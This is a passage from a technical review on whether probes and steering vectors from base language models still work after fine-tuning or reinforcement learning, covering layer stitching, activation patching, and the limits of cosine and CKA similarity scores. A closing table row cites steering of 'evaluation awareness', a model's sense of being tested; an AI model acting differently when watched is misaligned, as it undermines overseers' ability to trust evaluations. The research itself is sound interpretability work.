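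Which layers appear to matter also depends on the measure. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) exchanged only feed-forward blocks between base and instruction-tuned models and measured how far predictions decoded from the last layers were from the model's final prediction. Exchanging late blocks changed this distance most, while random changes of matching size had almost no effect. Zhou cautions that the effect of late blocks can still depend on what earlier layers compute.

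### Limits of the early-layer result

On the chats, only one direction of the exchange supports the early-layer result. In Apertus, SFT lowered d′ from −0.23 to −0.73. Replacing the SFT model's first eight layers with the base model's brought it back to −0.27. But putting the first eight SFT layers into the base model lowered it only to −0.31, and it took 16 SFT layers to reach −0.70.

Sharma and Trivedi explain why states must be exchanged both ways between the base and fine-tuned models. If putting base states into the fine-tuned model removes a trained behavior, either training made its change in the lower layers or the upper layers can't overcome the base states. To show that the fine-tuned lower layers are enough to produce the behavior, one must show that their states also produce it in the base model. Sharma and Trivedi found that some behaviors need many more fine-tuned layers to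 install than base layers to remove.

Some hybrids also scored outside the range between their two parents' scores. The Apertus hybrid that combined the first layer of the SFT model with the upper layers of the base model scored 0.73 on the summaries, well above the base model's 0.43. Six of the 18 Apertus hybrids and four of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids reliably fell outside the range.

As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on statements of diverse facts, which both checkpoints had judged about equally well. No hybrid was more than 0.08 outside the range of its two parent checkpoints, so stitching doesn't disturb every judgment. But the models judged those statements far better than chance. Their scores for the summaries were close together, so a small disturbance could reorder the summaries. A judgment that was near chance and unchanged by SFT would have been a better control.

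The text states also mattered in some cases. In Apertus, when Laubrock inserted SFT text states into the base model at layers 2 to 12, they transferred 22–46% of the difference on the summaries. Base text states inserted into the SFT model transferred 30–64% at layers 4 to 12. From layer 14 on, the text states had no effect. The instruction before the text also accounted for part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

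### Negated statements

The negated statements provide the strongest evidence for a changed representation. SFT greatly improved OLMo 2's and Apertus's answers on these statements, while fresh probes stayed at the ceiling.

Stitching located this improvement mainly in layers 9 to 16. To find the positions involved, Laubrock inserted states from the SFT model into the base model for 100 pairs of statements. In OLMo 2, inserting the statement's own states at layer 12 raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59. The SFT model's d′ was 3.09, so these states accounted for 82% of the difference between the two models.

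| Layer in OLMo 2 | Share from states on the statement | Share from states after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly. The difference then moved to the later positions. Laubrock found the same pattern when the statement came before the question, so the change can't be explained by the model having already processed the question.

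In Apertus, the statement states transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In Gemma 3 4B, the direction of the exchange again mattered a lot. The post-trained model's statement states transferred at most 19% of the improvement to the base model, but the base model's statement states removed nearly all of it when put into the post-trained model. The new statement states were thus necessary for the improvement but far from sufficient. The Gemma base models' results are less certain because these models put little probability on either answer word.

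Probes trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" also gave different results on negated ones after SFT. In the base checkpoints, they tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. Their scores apparently depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Probes trained the same way on the SFT checkpoints had d′ values of 0.69 and 3.05. Laubrock didn't test probes from one checkpoint on another using the statement tokens, so it isn't known whether an old direction would still have worked there.

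Laubrock steered the activations at the last prompt position in layer 21 along each checkpoint's own truth direction for negated statements. In the base models, probes could read the truth perfectly, but steering moved the answers no more than control directions did. In the SFT models, steering moved the answers more than the controls did and in the right direction, by 0.36 in log-odds for Apertus and 1.07 for OLMo 2.

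Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check. The direction is the difference between the average states for true and false statements at the position that produces the answer. If the answer depends roughly linearly on that state, pushing the state along the direction must reproduce the difference between the model's answers to true and false statements, so the push will have little effect whenever the model answers badly.

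### Redirecting the answers with 2,000 examples

SFT may have improved judgments of truth and harmed judgments of authorship because of its training data. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in the data for OLMo 2 but none to judge authorship. To test whether such examples can change the answers, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in most runs, added 1,994 short judgments of German news texts. The runs differed only in these additions, and the table gives the resulting d′ for authorship.

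| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship, formal texts labeled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and summaries but made them worse than chance on the chats. On the text itself, using a probe from the base model on the fine-tuned one, or the reverse, lowered d′ by at most 0.02, apart from one drop of 0.15. At the last position, it lowered d′ for newspaper segments in the upper layers by 2.09 when the model had been trained with correct labels, and by 0.22 when it had been trained without added judgments.

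Random labels also caused a loss of 0.86 there but barely changed the answers to those texts, so a failing probe at the answer position is a poor measure of how much the behavior has changed.

The model had apparently learned to answer from information about news authorship that the base model already represented, which could explain the result on the chats. A probe that Laubrock trained on news in the base model ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d′ of −0.44, because the signs of AI authorship differ between the two kinds of text. The model's answers to individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores after training with correct labels, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Classifiers based only on words or characters predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43.

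This is good evidence that a few labeled examples can redirect a readout while barely changing the text representation. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo's official SFT. The runs without authorship examples didn't reproduce that decline, perhaps because they used about 2% of the official conversations and trained only small additions to the weights.

### Moving knowledge between checkpoints

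Du and colleagues used patching to compare how checkpoints represent facts. They paired true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then ran the model on the false statement, replaced one state at a time with the corresponding state from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE toward TRUE.

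Within each model, the states that mattered were on the subject, the object and the last token. Maps of each state's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version had correlations of at least 0.98. But Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which could hide differences in the weaker effects.

They also took the true statement's state from one checkpoint and inserted it into the other checkpoint's run on the false statement. This almost always worked from base to post-trained models but often failed from post-trained to base models. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones. They show these results only as heatmaps, so the size of the asymmetry is unclear.

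The successful transfers are consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that truth directions from the base model still steer post-trained models. The failures are harder to interpret because post-training may have produced states that the base model can't use, or it may have spread the information over several positions, so that replacing one state wouldn't be enough. Du and colleagues also didn't report a control that inserts the other checkpoint's state for the same false statement.

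Transfers from a trained model to its base can succeed, as Laubrock's did in OLMo 2 when all the states on the statement were exchanged together. Prakash and colleagues studied prompts that list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. Inserting activations from the fine-tuned models into the attention heads that the base model uses for the task improved the base model's performance too.

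The model's states on the prompt may also explain only part of a behavior when the model writes a long answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then exchanged stored keys and values, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, between the original and fine-tuned models. They tested whether the fine-tuned model's stored values were enough to produce the behavior in the original model, and whether the fine-tuned model needed them.

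For habits such as always answering in German, the answer to both questions was mostly yes. For skills such as extracting records in a fixed format, the answer was mostly no, so these skills depended on the weights in use while the model wrote. After full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates, the models seemed to rely less on the stored values.

### When the probe transfers but steering fails

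Suppose we take a truth direction from layer 12 of a base model, at the end of a statement. The frozen probe has an AUC of 0.95 in the base model and 0.93 after SFT. A push along the direction raises the log-odds of TRUE by 4.0 in the base model, but the same push raises them by only 0.3 after SFT. These numbers are made up.

1. **Try the native direction.** Use the same layer, position and prompt, and test several strengths. If it steers well, it can replace the old steering vector, and the old probe can stay. In this example, the native direction raises the log-odds by only 0.4, so a new vector at the same place won't help.

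2. **Steer the hybrids.** Stitch the checkpoints at layer 12 and push along the old direction where they join. Laubrock didn't steer hybrids, but doing so would show whether the lost effect depends on the upper layers or on the activations they receive.

| | Base upper layers | SFT upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| SFT lower layers | 3.6 | 0.3 |

The result here depends on the upper layers. The SFT model's upper layers barely respond to steering, whichever checkpoint produced the activations. If the result had depended on the lower layers, the next step would be to check whether the activations had grown or their coordinates had changed.

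3. **Find where the SFT model uses the information.** Run it on pairs of true and false statements and exchange their states at different layers and positions. Suppose the statement's states transfer 80% of the difference between the answers at layer 6 but only 5% at layer 12, where the states on the answer cue transfer 90%. The model has then read the statement before layer 12, so a push on the statement at that layer comes too late.

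4. **Steer there instead.** Compute new directions on the statement at layer 6 and on the answer cue at layer 12, and compare both with random directions. If neither works although exchanging the states does, a single fixed vector may be too simple. An exchange gives every token and every prompt its own new state, while steering adds the same vector each time. Pushes along several directions would be the next thing to try.

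5. **Check longer answers separately.** If steering changes a one-word answer but not a longer explanation, exchange the stored keys and values of the prompt as well. If this doesn't transfer the behavior in either direction, the behavior depends mainly on computation during the answer, and the push has to continue while the model writes.

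## What cosine and CKA scores can and cannot show

Testing an old direction takes labeled texts, a native direction for comparison and many steered runs. Computing a similarity score takes much less work. A researcher runs the same texts through both checkpoints and compares the activations, often without labels. If the score at a layer showed whether old directions still work there, researchers could skip most of the tests.

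### Three cosines

Studies of further training report cosines between three kinds of vectors:

- the activations that two checkpoints produce for the same text, at the same layer and position
- the two checkpoints' mean differences for a concept
- the weights of probes trained separately on each checkpoint

Activations from before and after further training can have a cosine near 1 even when the old and new concept directions have a cosine of 0. Suppose the first entry of every activation is 10, the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the third is 0. Further training moves the 1 and −1 to the third entry and leaves 0 in the second. The activation for a true statement changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and the cosine between the two is 100/101, or about 0.99. But the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements changes from (0, 2, 0) to (0,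 0, 2), and these are perpendicular. A frozen probe on the second entry can no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

The cosine between old and new activations can also be low even though the old direction still separates the classes. If training adds 10 to an entry that was 0 in every activation, (1, 0) becomes (1, 10), and the cosine between the two is only 0.10. The difference between the class means stays the same, so the old direction separates the classes as well as before.

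Probe weights can change while the mean difference stays the same. In the earlier example of two correlated entries, reversing the correlation changes the best probe from (1, 2) to (1, −2). The cosine between these probes is −0.6, although the cosine between the mean differences is 1.

The cosine between mean differences, cos θ, already appeared in the round-cloud formula for a frozen probe. For clouds of any shape, a probe along the old mean difference has

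d′ = δ cos θ / s,

where δ is again the distance between the new class averages and s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores within a class. The cosine gives only one of the three quantities in this formula. With a cosine of 0.1, a distance of 20 and s = 1, the probe has a d′ of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. With a cosine of 0.9, a distance of 1 and s = 3, it has a d′ of 0.3 and an AUC of 0.58.

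A very high cosine between activations can guarantee that a probe still works. If the cosine for a text is c and the activation's length ‖h‖ stays the same, the activation has moved by

‖h‖ √(2(1 − c)),

and its score along a direction of length 1 can't have changed by more than that. For activations of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9998, the limit is 0.2. If the average scores of the two classes used to lie 1 apart, they still lie at least 0.6 apart.

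At a cosine of 0.79, the lowest value Tsatsos found after distillation, the limit is 6.5, which guarantees nothing. The old probes in that study still worked about as well as before, even though the mean differences had turned by 17° to 35°. So a cosine near 1 can rule out a large loss in reading, but a lower cosine doesn't show a loss.

### Linear CKA

CKA compares the overall arrangement of the activations rather than individual vectors. To compute its linear version, a researcher runs n texts through both checkpoints and writes the activations from one layer as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting each column's mean,

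CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

CKA is also a cosine, taken between the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is treated as one long vector. XXᵀ has one row and one column for each text, and each entry is the dot product of two texts' activations in one checkpoint. YYᵀ is the corresponding matrix for the other checkpoint. CKA is therefore high when pairs of texts with similar activations in one checkpoint also have similar activations in the other.

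CKA stays the same if you rotate or reflect all the activations, multiply them by one common factor, or add the same vector to each. A similarity score can't distinguish activations that differ only by changes that don't affect it, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

CKA does change when training stretches some entries and shrinks others. In the earlier example of a change in coordinates, training multiplied one entry by 4 and the other by 1/4. If the entries are uncorrelated and had equal variance before this training, CKA falls to 0.71, even though the later layers can undo the change exactly and compute the same outputs.

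### High scores for directions that no longer work

A cosine or CKA score computed at layer L depends only on the texts and the layers up to L. Steering at L also depends on the layers above, so these scores cannot determine its effect. Suppose further training leaves the activations of the made-up model from the beginning unchanged, at (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, but makes its output depend on the second entry instead of the first. All three cosines and CKA are 1, but changing the first entry no longer affects the output.

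Computing the scores at every layer wouldn't solve this problem, because both checkpoints give every statement the same log-odds, so even their outputs match. The checkpoints differ only on activations such as (1, −1), which steering produces but ordinary statements don't, and cosine and CKA scores normally come from unsteered runs.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split image classifiers at one layer and used a linear map to connect the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. CKA did not reliably indicate how well the combined networks performed. The paper also cites a study of networks that learn several tasks in turn, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply.

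A rotation can make a direction useless for both reading and steering while CKA stays at exactly 1. In the earlier two-entry example with round clouds, the direction (1, 0) has an AUC of 0.92, and we can assume the output equals the first entry. If training then rotates every activation by 90° and adjusts the later weights to keep the outputs the same, the old direction's AUC falls to 0.50 and pushing along it no longer changes the output. A 180° rotation would instead lower its AUC to 0.08 and reverse the effect of steering.

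The cosine between mean differences would detect both rotations, with values of 0 and −1. Further training starts from the old coordinates, so a rotation this large is unlikely, but a CKA near 1 is not evidence against it.

CKA also depends mostly on the components of the activations that vary most. Suppose the activations have two independent components with variances of 99 and 1, and training replaces the smaller one with independent noise of the same variance. Then

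CKA = 99² / (99² + 1²) = 0.9999.

CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so a component with 1% of the total variance has only about 0.01% of the weight in the score. That component could contain all the model's information about a concept. If true statements average 0.9 on it and false ones −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44 within each class, a probe has an AUC of 0.998 before training. After training, no probe can do better than chance.

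A low CKA can be just as misleading. Suppose the concept's component has a variance of 1 and training adds an unrelated component with a variance of 99. CKA falls to 0.01, but the old direction can still read the concept exactly as before. If later layers still process the concept's component the same way, the direction can also still steer.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

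Behavior can change greatly while CKA barely changes. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 27 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and science (mid-training), then applied reinforcement learning. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each text's tokens and computed CKA from 200 texts of each kind.

The table compares each stage's effect on CKA with its effect on accuracy. CKA is measured on school mathematics problems, at the layer where the activations changed most. Accuracy is measured on 200 harder problems from MATH-500, which the models didn't see during reinforcement learning.

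| Model | Training stage | Lowest CKA | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | Mid-training | 0.63 | 16.9% → 75.5% |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Mid-training | 0.78 | 2.6% → 43.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Mid-training | 0.41 | 66.6% → 61.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% |

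The size of a change in CKA reveals little about how accuracy changes. Nemotron-H's accuracy fell by 5 points after mid-training, which greatly changed the arrangement of its activations, but rose by 21 points after reinforcement learning, which barely changed it.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry that mid-training created. This is true of the averaged activations on these texts. But outputs can't differ this much unless the computation differs somewhere. The difference may build up while the model generates its answer, which this comparison doesn't cover. It may also lie in components with too little variance to affect CKA.

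Averaging over tokens can also hide a change at a single position. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose activations vary independently and equally, and training replaces the last token's activation with an unrelated one. CKA between the averages before and after training is still 0.99², or about 0.98. If the tokens' activations are positively correlated, as we would expect within one text, CKA will usually be closer to 1. Steering often depends on the last position, because the model produces its answer there.

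*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT when both gave similar accuracy on a new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity between the trained model's activations and the original model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. In the PRISM results, by contrast, models with almost unchanged activations differed greatly in accuracy.

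These scores aren't comparable with PRISM's. PRISM labels its scores CKA in a figure caption, but they come from CKNNA, a variant that counts only pairs of texts that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both models. CKNNA therefore measures whether small neighborhoods stay the same, while broad differences, such as those between topics, can dominate ordinary CKA. The same two models could have a CKNNA of 0.94 and a CKA of 0.999.

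The SFT models, which had the lower score, also lost more of their earlier abilities. To test what predicts such losses, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier about 500 times with each of several methods. The size of the change in its activations explained 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between its old and new outputs on the new task explained 96%.

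That experiment measured distances between activations rather than CKA, and results from a toy classifier may not hold for language models. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. But even a perfect predictor of forgetting wouldn't necessarily predict steering. In the made-up model whose readout moved to another entry, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is zero, yet the old direction no longer steers.

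### Text positions and answer positions

Laubrock computed CKA separately for the tokens of a text and for the position where the model forms its answer. On the textbook summaries, CKA ranged from 0.97 to 0.999 at the text positions in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. At the answer position, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with medians of 0.65 to 0.85. CKA computed on the text alone would not have shown most of this change.

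In these three families, the scores broadly agree with the probe tests, in which transferred probes lost much more at the answer position than on the text.

The Gemma 3 models don't fit this pattern. Their CKA fell as low as 0.42 at text positions, where the medians were 0.80 to 0.83, and the medians at the answer position were only 0.20 to 0.31. But a lower CKA didn't mean a larger loss when probes read the text. The Gemma 3 probes still transferred well there, losing at most 0.16 in d′ on the short chats. The largest loss on any text, 0.54, occurred in the top layers of OLMo 2, a family with a CKA of at least 0.97.

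Laubrock also warns that CKA is biased upward when the number of texts is small compared with the number of activation entries. A simple calculation shows how large this bias can be. For two completely unrelated sets of normally distributed activations with the same covariance, the expected score is approximately

R / (R + n),

where n is the number of texts and R is the effective number of dimensions. R equals the number of entries if the variance is spread evenly over all of them, and is smaller if a few directions dominate.

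Laubrock used 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. With those numbers, unrelated activations would score about 0.94 if the variance were spread evenly across dimensions, but only 0.08 if it were concentrated in about 20 of them. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so the bias is probably well below 0.94. It weakens the claim that a score of 0.97 means near-identity more than it weakens the contrast between the text and answer positions.

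The same bias affects the PRISM scores. Runwal and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of their 200 texts and found that the scores varied by at most 0.0001. The choice of texts therefore made little difference, but this test doesn't measure the bias, which affects every draw. The bias alone couldn't make unrelated activations score 0.9999, but it could make a moderate change look smaller. If the variance were evenly spread, a true CKA of 0.98 would appear as about 0.999 on 200 texts.

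### Layers that change and layers that matter

The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that most affect the output. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

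One study measured change by comparing attention patterns before and after fine-tuning and computing CKA at each layer. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, to between 0.7 and 0.9.

To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if one component passed on information from a corrupted prompt. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is the absolute value of

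g_v · Δh_v,

averaged over prompts. Here Δh_v is the change that the corruption of u causes in the input to v, and g_v is the gradient of the task score with respect to that input. This has the same form as the first-order effect of steering, which is also a gradient multiplied by a change in the activation.

Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task. Because the method is an approximation, they checked it by patching these connections, which lowered performance by 79–86%. Patching 400 random connections lowered it by 44–67%, so the selected connections mattered more, but the random ones also had a large effect.

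The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed the most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues describe the correlation between change and importance as weak, but they don't give a coefficient.

These results concern whole tasks rather than concept directions, and they measure a layer's importance after fine-tuning rather than how that importance changed. They still suggest that CKA is a poor guide to where to test steering, because a layer with a low score may influence the output much less than a layer with a score near 1.

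### Theorems about similarity and decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how closely linear decoders for two networks agree, averaged over random tasks.

A task here is a list z of target values, one for each text, such as 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. For the decoder that corresponds to CKA, the weights are proportional to Xᵀz in one checkpoint and Yᵀz in the other. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these are multiples of the two mean differences. The decoders' scores on the texts are then proportional to XXᵀz and YYᵀz, and the dot product of the two lists of scores is

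zᵀ(XXᵀ)(YYᵀ)z.

If the target values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this expression over all tasks is the numerator of CKA. The denominator scales the result so that identical activations give a CKA of 1. A high CKA therefore means that, when the texts are labeled at random, mean-difference probes fitted separately on the two checkpoints tend to give similar scores.

This score is an average, so it doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular concept. In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the average agreement is 0.9999, but the decoders don't agree at all on the concept in the smaller component. A more relevant score would use the concept's actual labels as z, which requires having those labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing networks on one chosen task in this way may be useful.

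Using decoders that correct for the covariance of the activations instead leads to a different measure, the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis. It weights the two components in the example equally and gives a score of 0.5, which makes the loss obvious. However, Klabunde and colleagues cite an objection that measures of this kind can treat all full-rank representations as equivalent when activations have more entries than there are texts. Studies with 200 texts and 4,096 entries meet this condition.

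Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved a stronger result under stricter conditions. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if the same holds for information about the input. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer is determined by the input.

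The reverse isn't true. Two checkpoints can contain the same information about the truth of a statement while retaining different information about its style.

"Similar" in this theorem means perfectly equivalent, so a CKA of 0.998 doesn't satisfy the condition. Functional similarity also concerns what an ideal decoder could extract, rather than what the model's existing layers extract. Almudévar and Ortega extend the definitions to limited decoders, such as linear ones, but the extended definitions still concern what a suitable decoder could recover.

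Neither result applies to a fixed direction, because both allow a different decoder for each checkpoint. After the 90° rotation in the earlier example, the two checkpoints contain the same information, CKA is 1, and a refitted probe works as well as the old one did, but the original direction, if not refitted, predicts the concept only at chance.

The theorems do not cover steering either, because they describe activations that come from the texts, and steering replaces those activations before they reach the later layers. A guarantee for steering would need an assumption about those layers, for example that the gradient g is nearly the same in both checkpoints. For small pushes, comparing g·v in the old and new checkpoints is therefore more informative about steering than any of the cosines or CKA, and it requires only unsteered runs.

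### Scores and test results

Few studies report both a similarity score and a test of the old direction. In the three cases below, the base model's direction steered well when its cosine with the native direction was high or 0.74, and poorly when the cosine was very low. A very low cosine may therefore be a useful warning, but three cases are too few to establish a threshold. In the 0.74 case, the same vectors had no effect in the base model, so the score can't be used to predict which checkpoint a vector will work in.

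The old probes could still read the concept when CKA on the text was as low as 0.42. No case in the table has both a similarity score and a proper test showing that the old direction could still be read but no longer steer, or the reverse.

| Case | Similarity score | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, four base models and their successors (Tsatsos) | Mean differences: cosine 0.82–0.96 | Old probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 | Not tested |
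| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B base to Instruct (Du and colleagues) | Mean differences: high cosine | Old probe at most 2.3 points below the native one | Old direction kept at least 96% of the native effect |
| Refusal, Llama-3.1-8B base to Instruct (Du and colleagues) | Mean differences: very low cosine | Not tested | Old direction kept 8% of the native effect |
| Backtracking, Llama-3.1-8B base to R1-distilled (Ward and colleagues) | Mean differences: cosine 0.74 | Appeared poor, but no AUC | Old direction about as strong as the native one; neither worked in the base model |
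| Evaluation awareness, OLMo 3 32B base to SFT (Heidari and colleagues) | Mean differences: cosine 0.83 | Native reading improved; old direction not tested | Native steering weakened; old direction not tested |
| Reasoning and factual questions, Qwen3-0.6B before and after GRPO (Nabi) | Mean differences: cosine 0.453; probe weights: 0.445 | Refitted probes had an AUC of 1.00; old probe not tested | Not tested |
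| Authorship, text positions in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus (Laubrock) | CKA 0.97–0.999 | Transferred probes lost at most 0.16 in d′ on the chats | Old direction not tested |
| Authorship, text positions in Gemma 3 (Laubrock) | CKA 0.42–0.99 | Transferred probes lost at most 0.16 in d′ on the chats | Old direction not tested |
| Authorship, answer position in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus (Laubrock) | CKA 0.44–0.99 | Transferred probes lost 0.7–1.9 in d′ in the upper layers, averaged over all six families | Old direction not tested |
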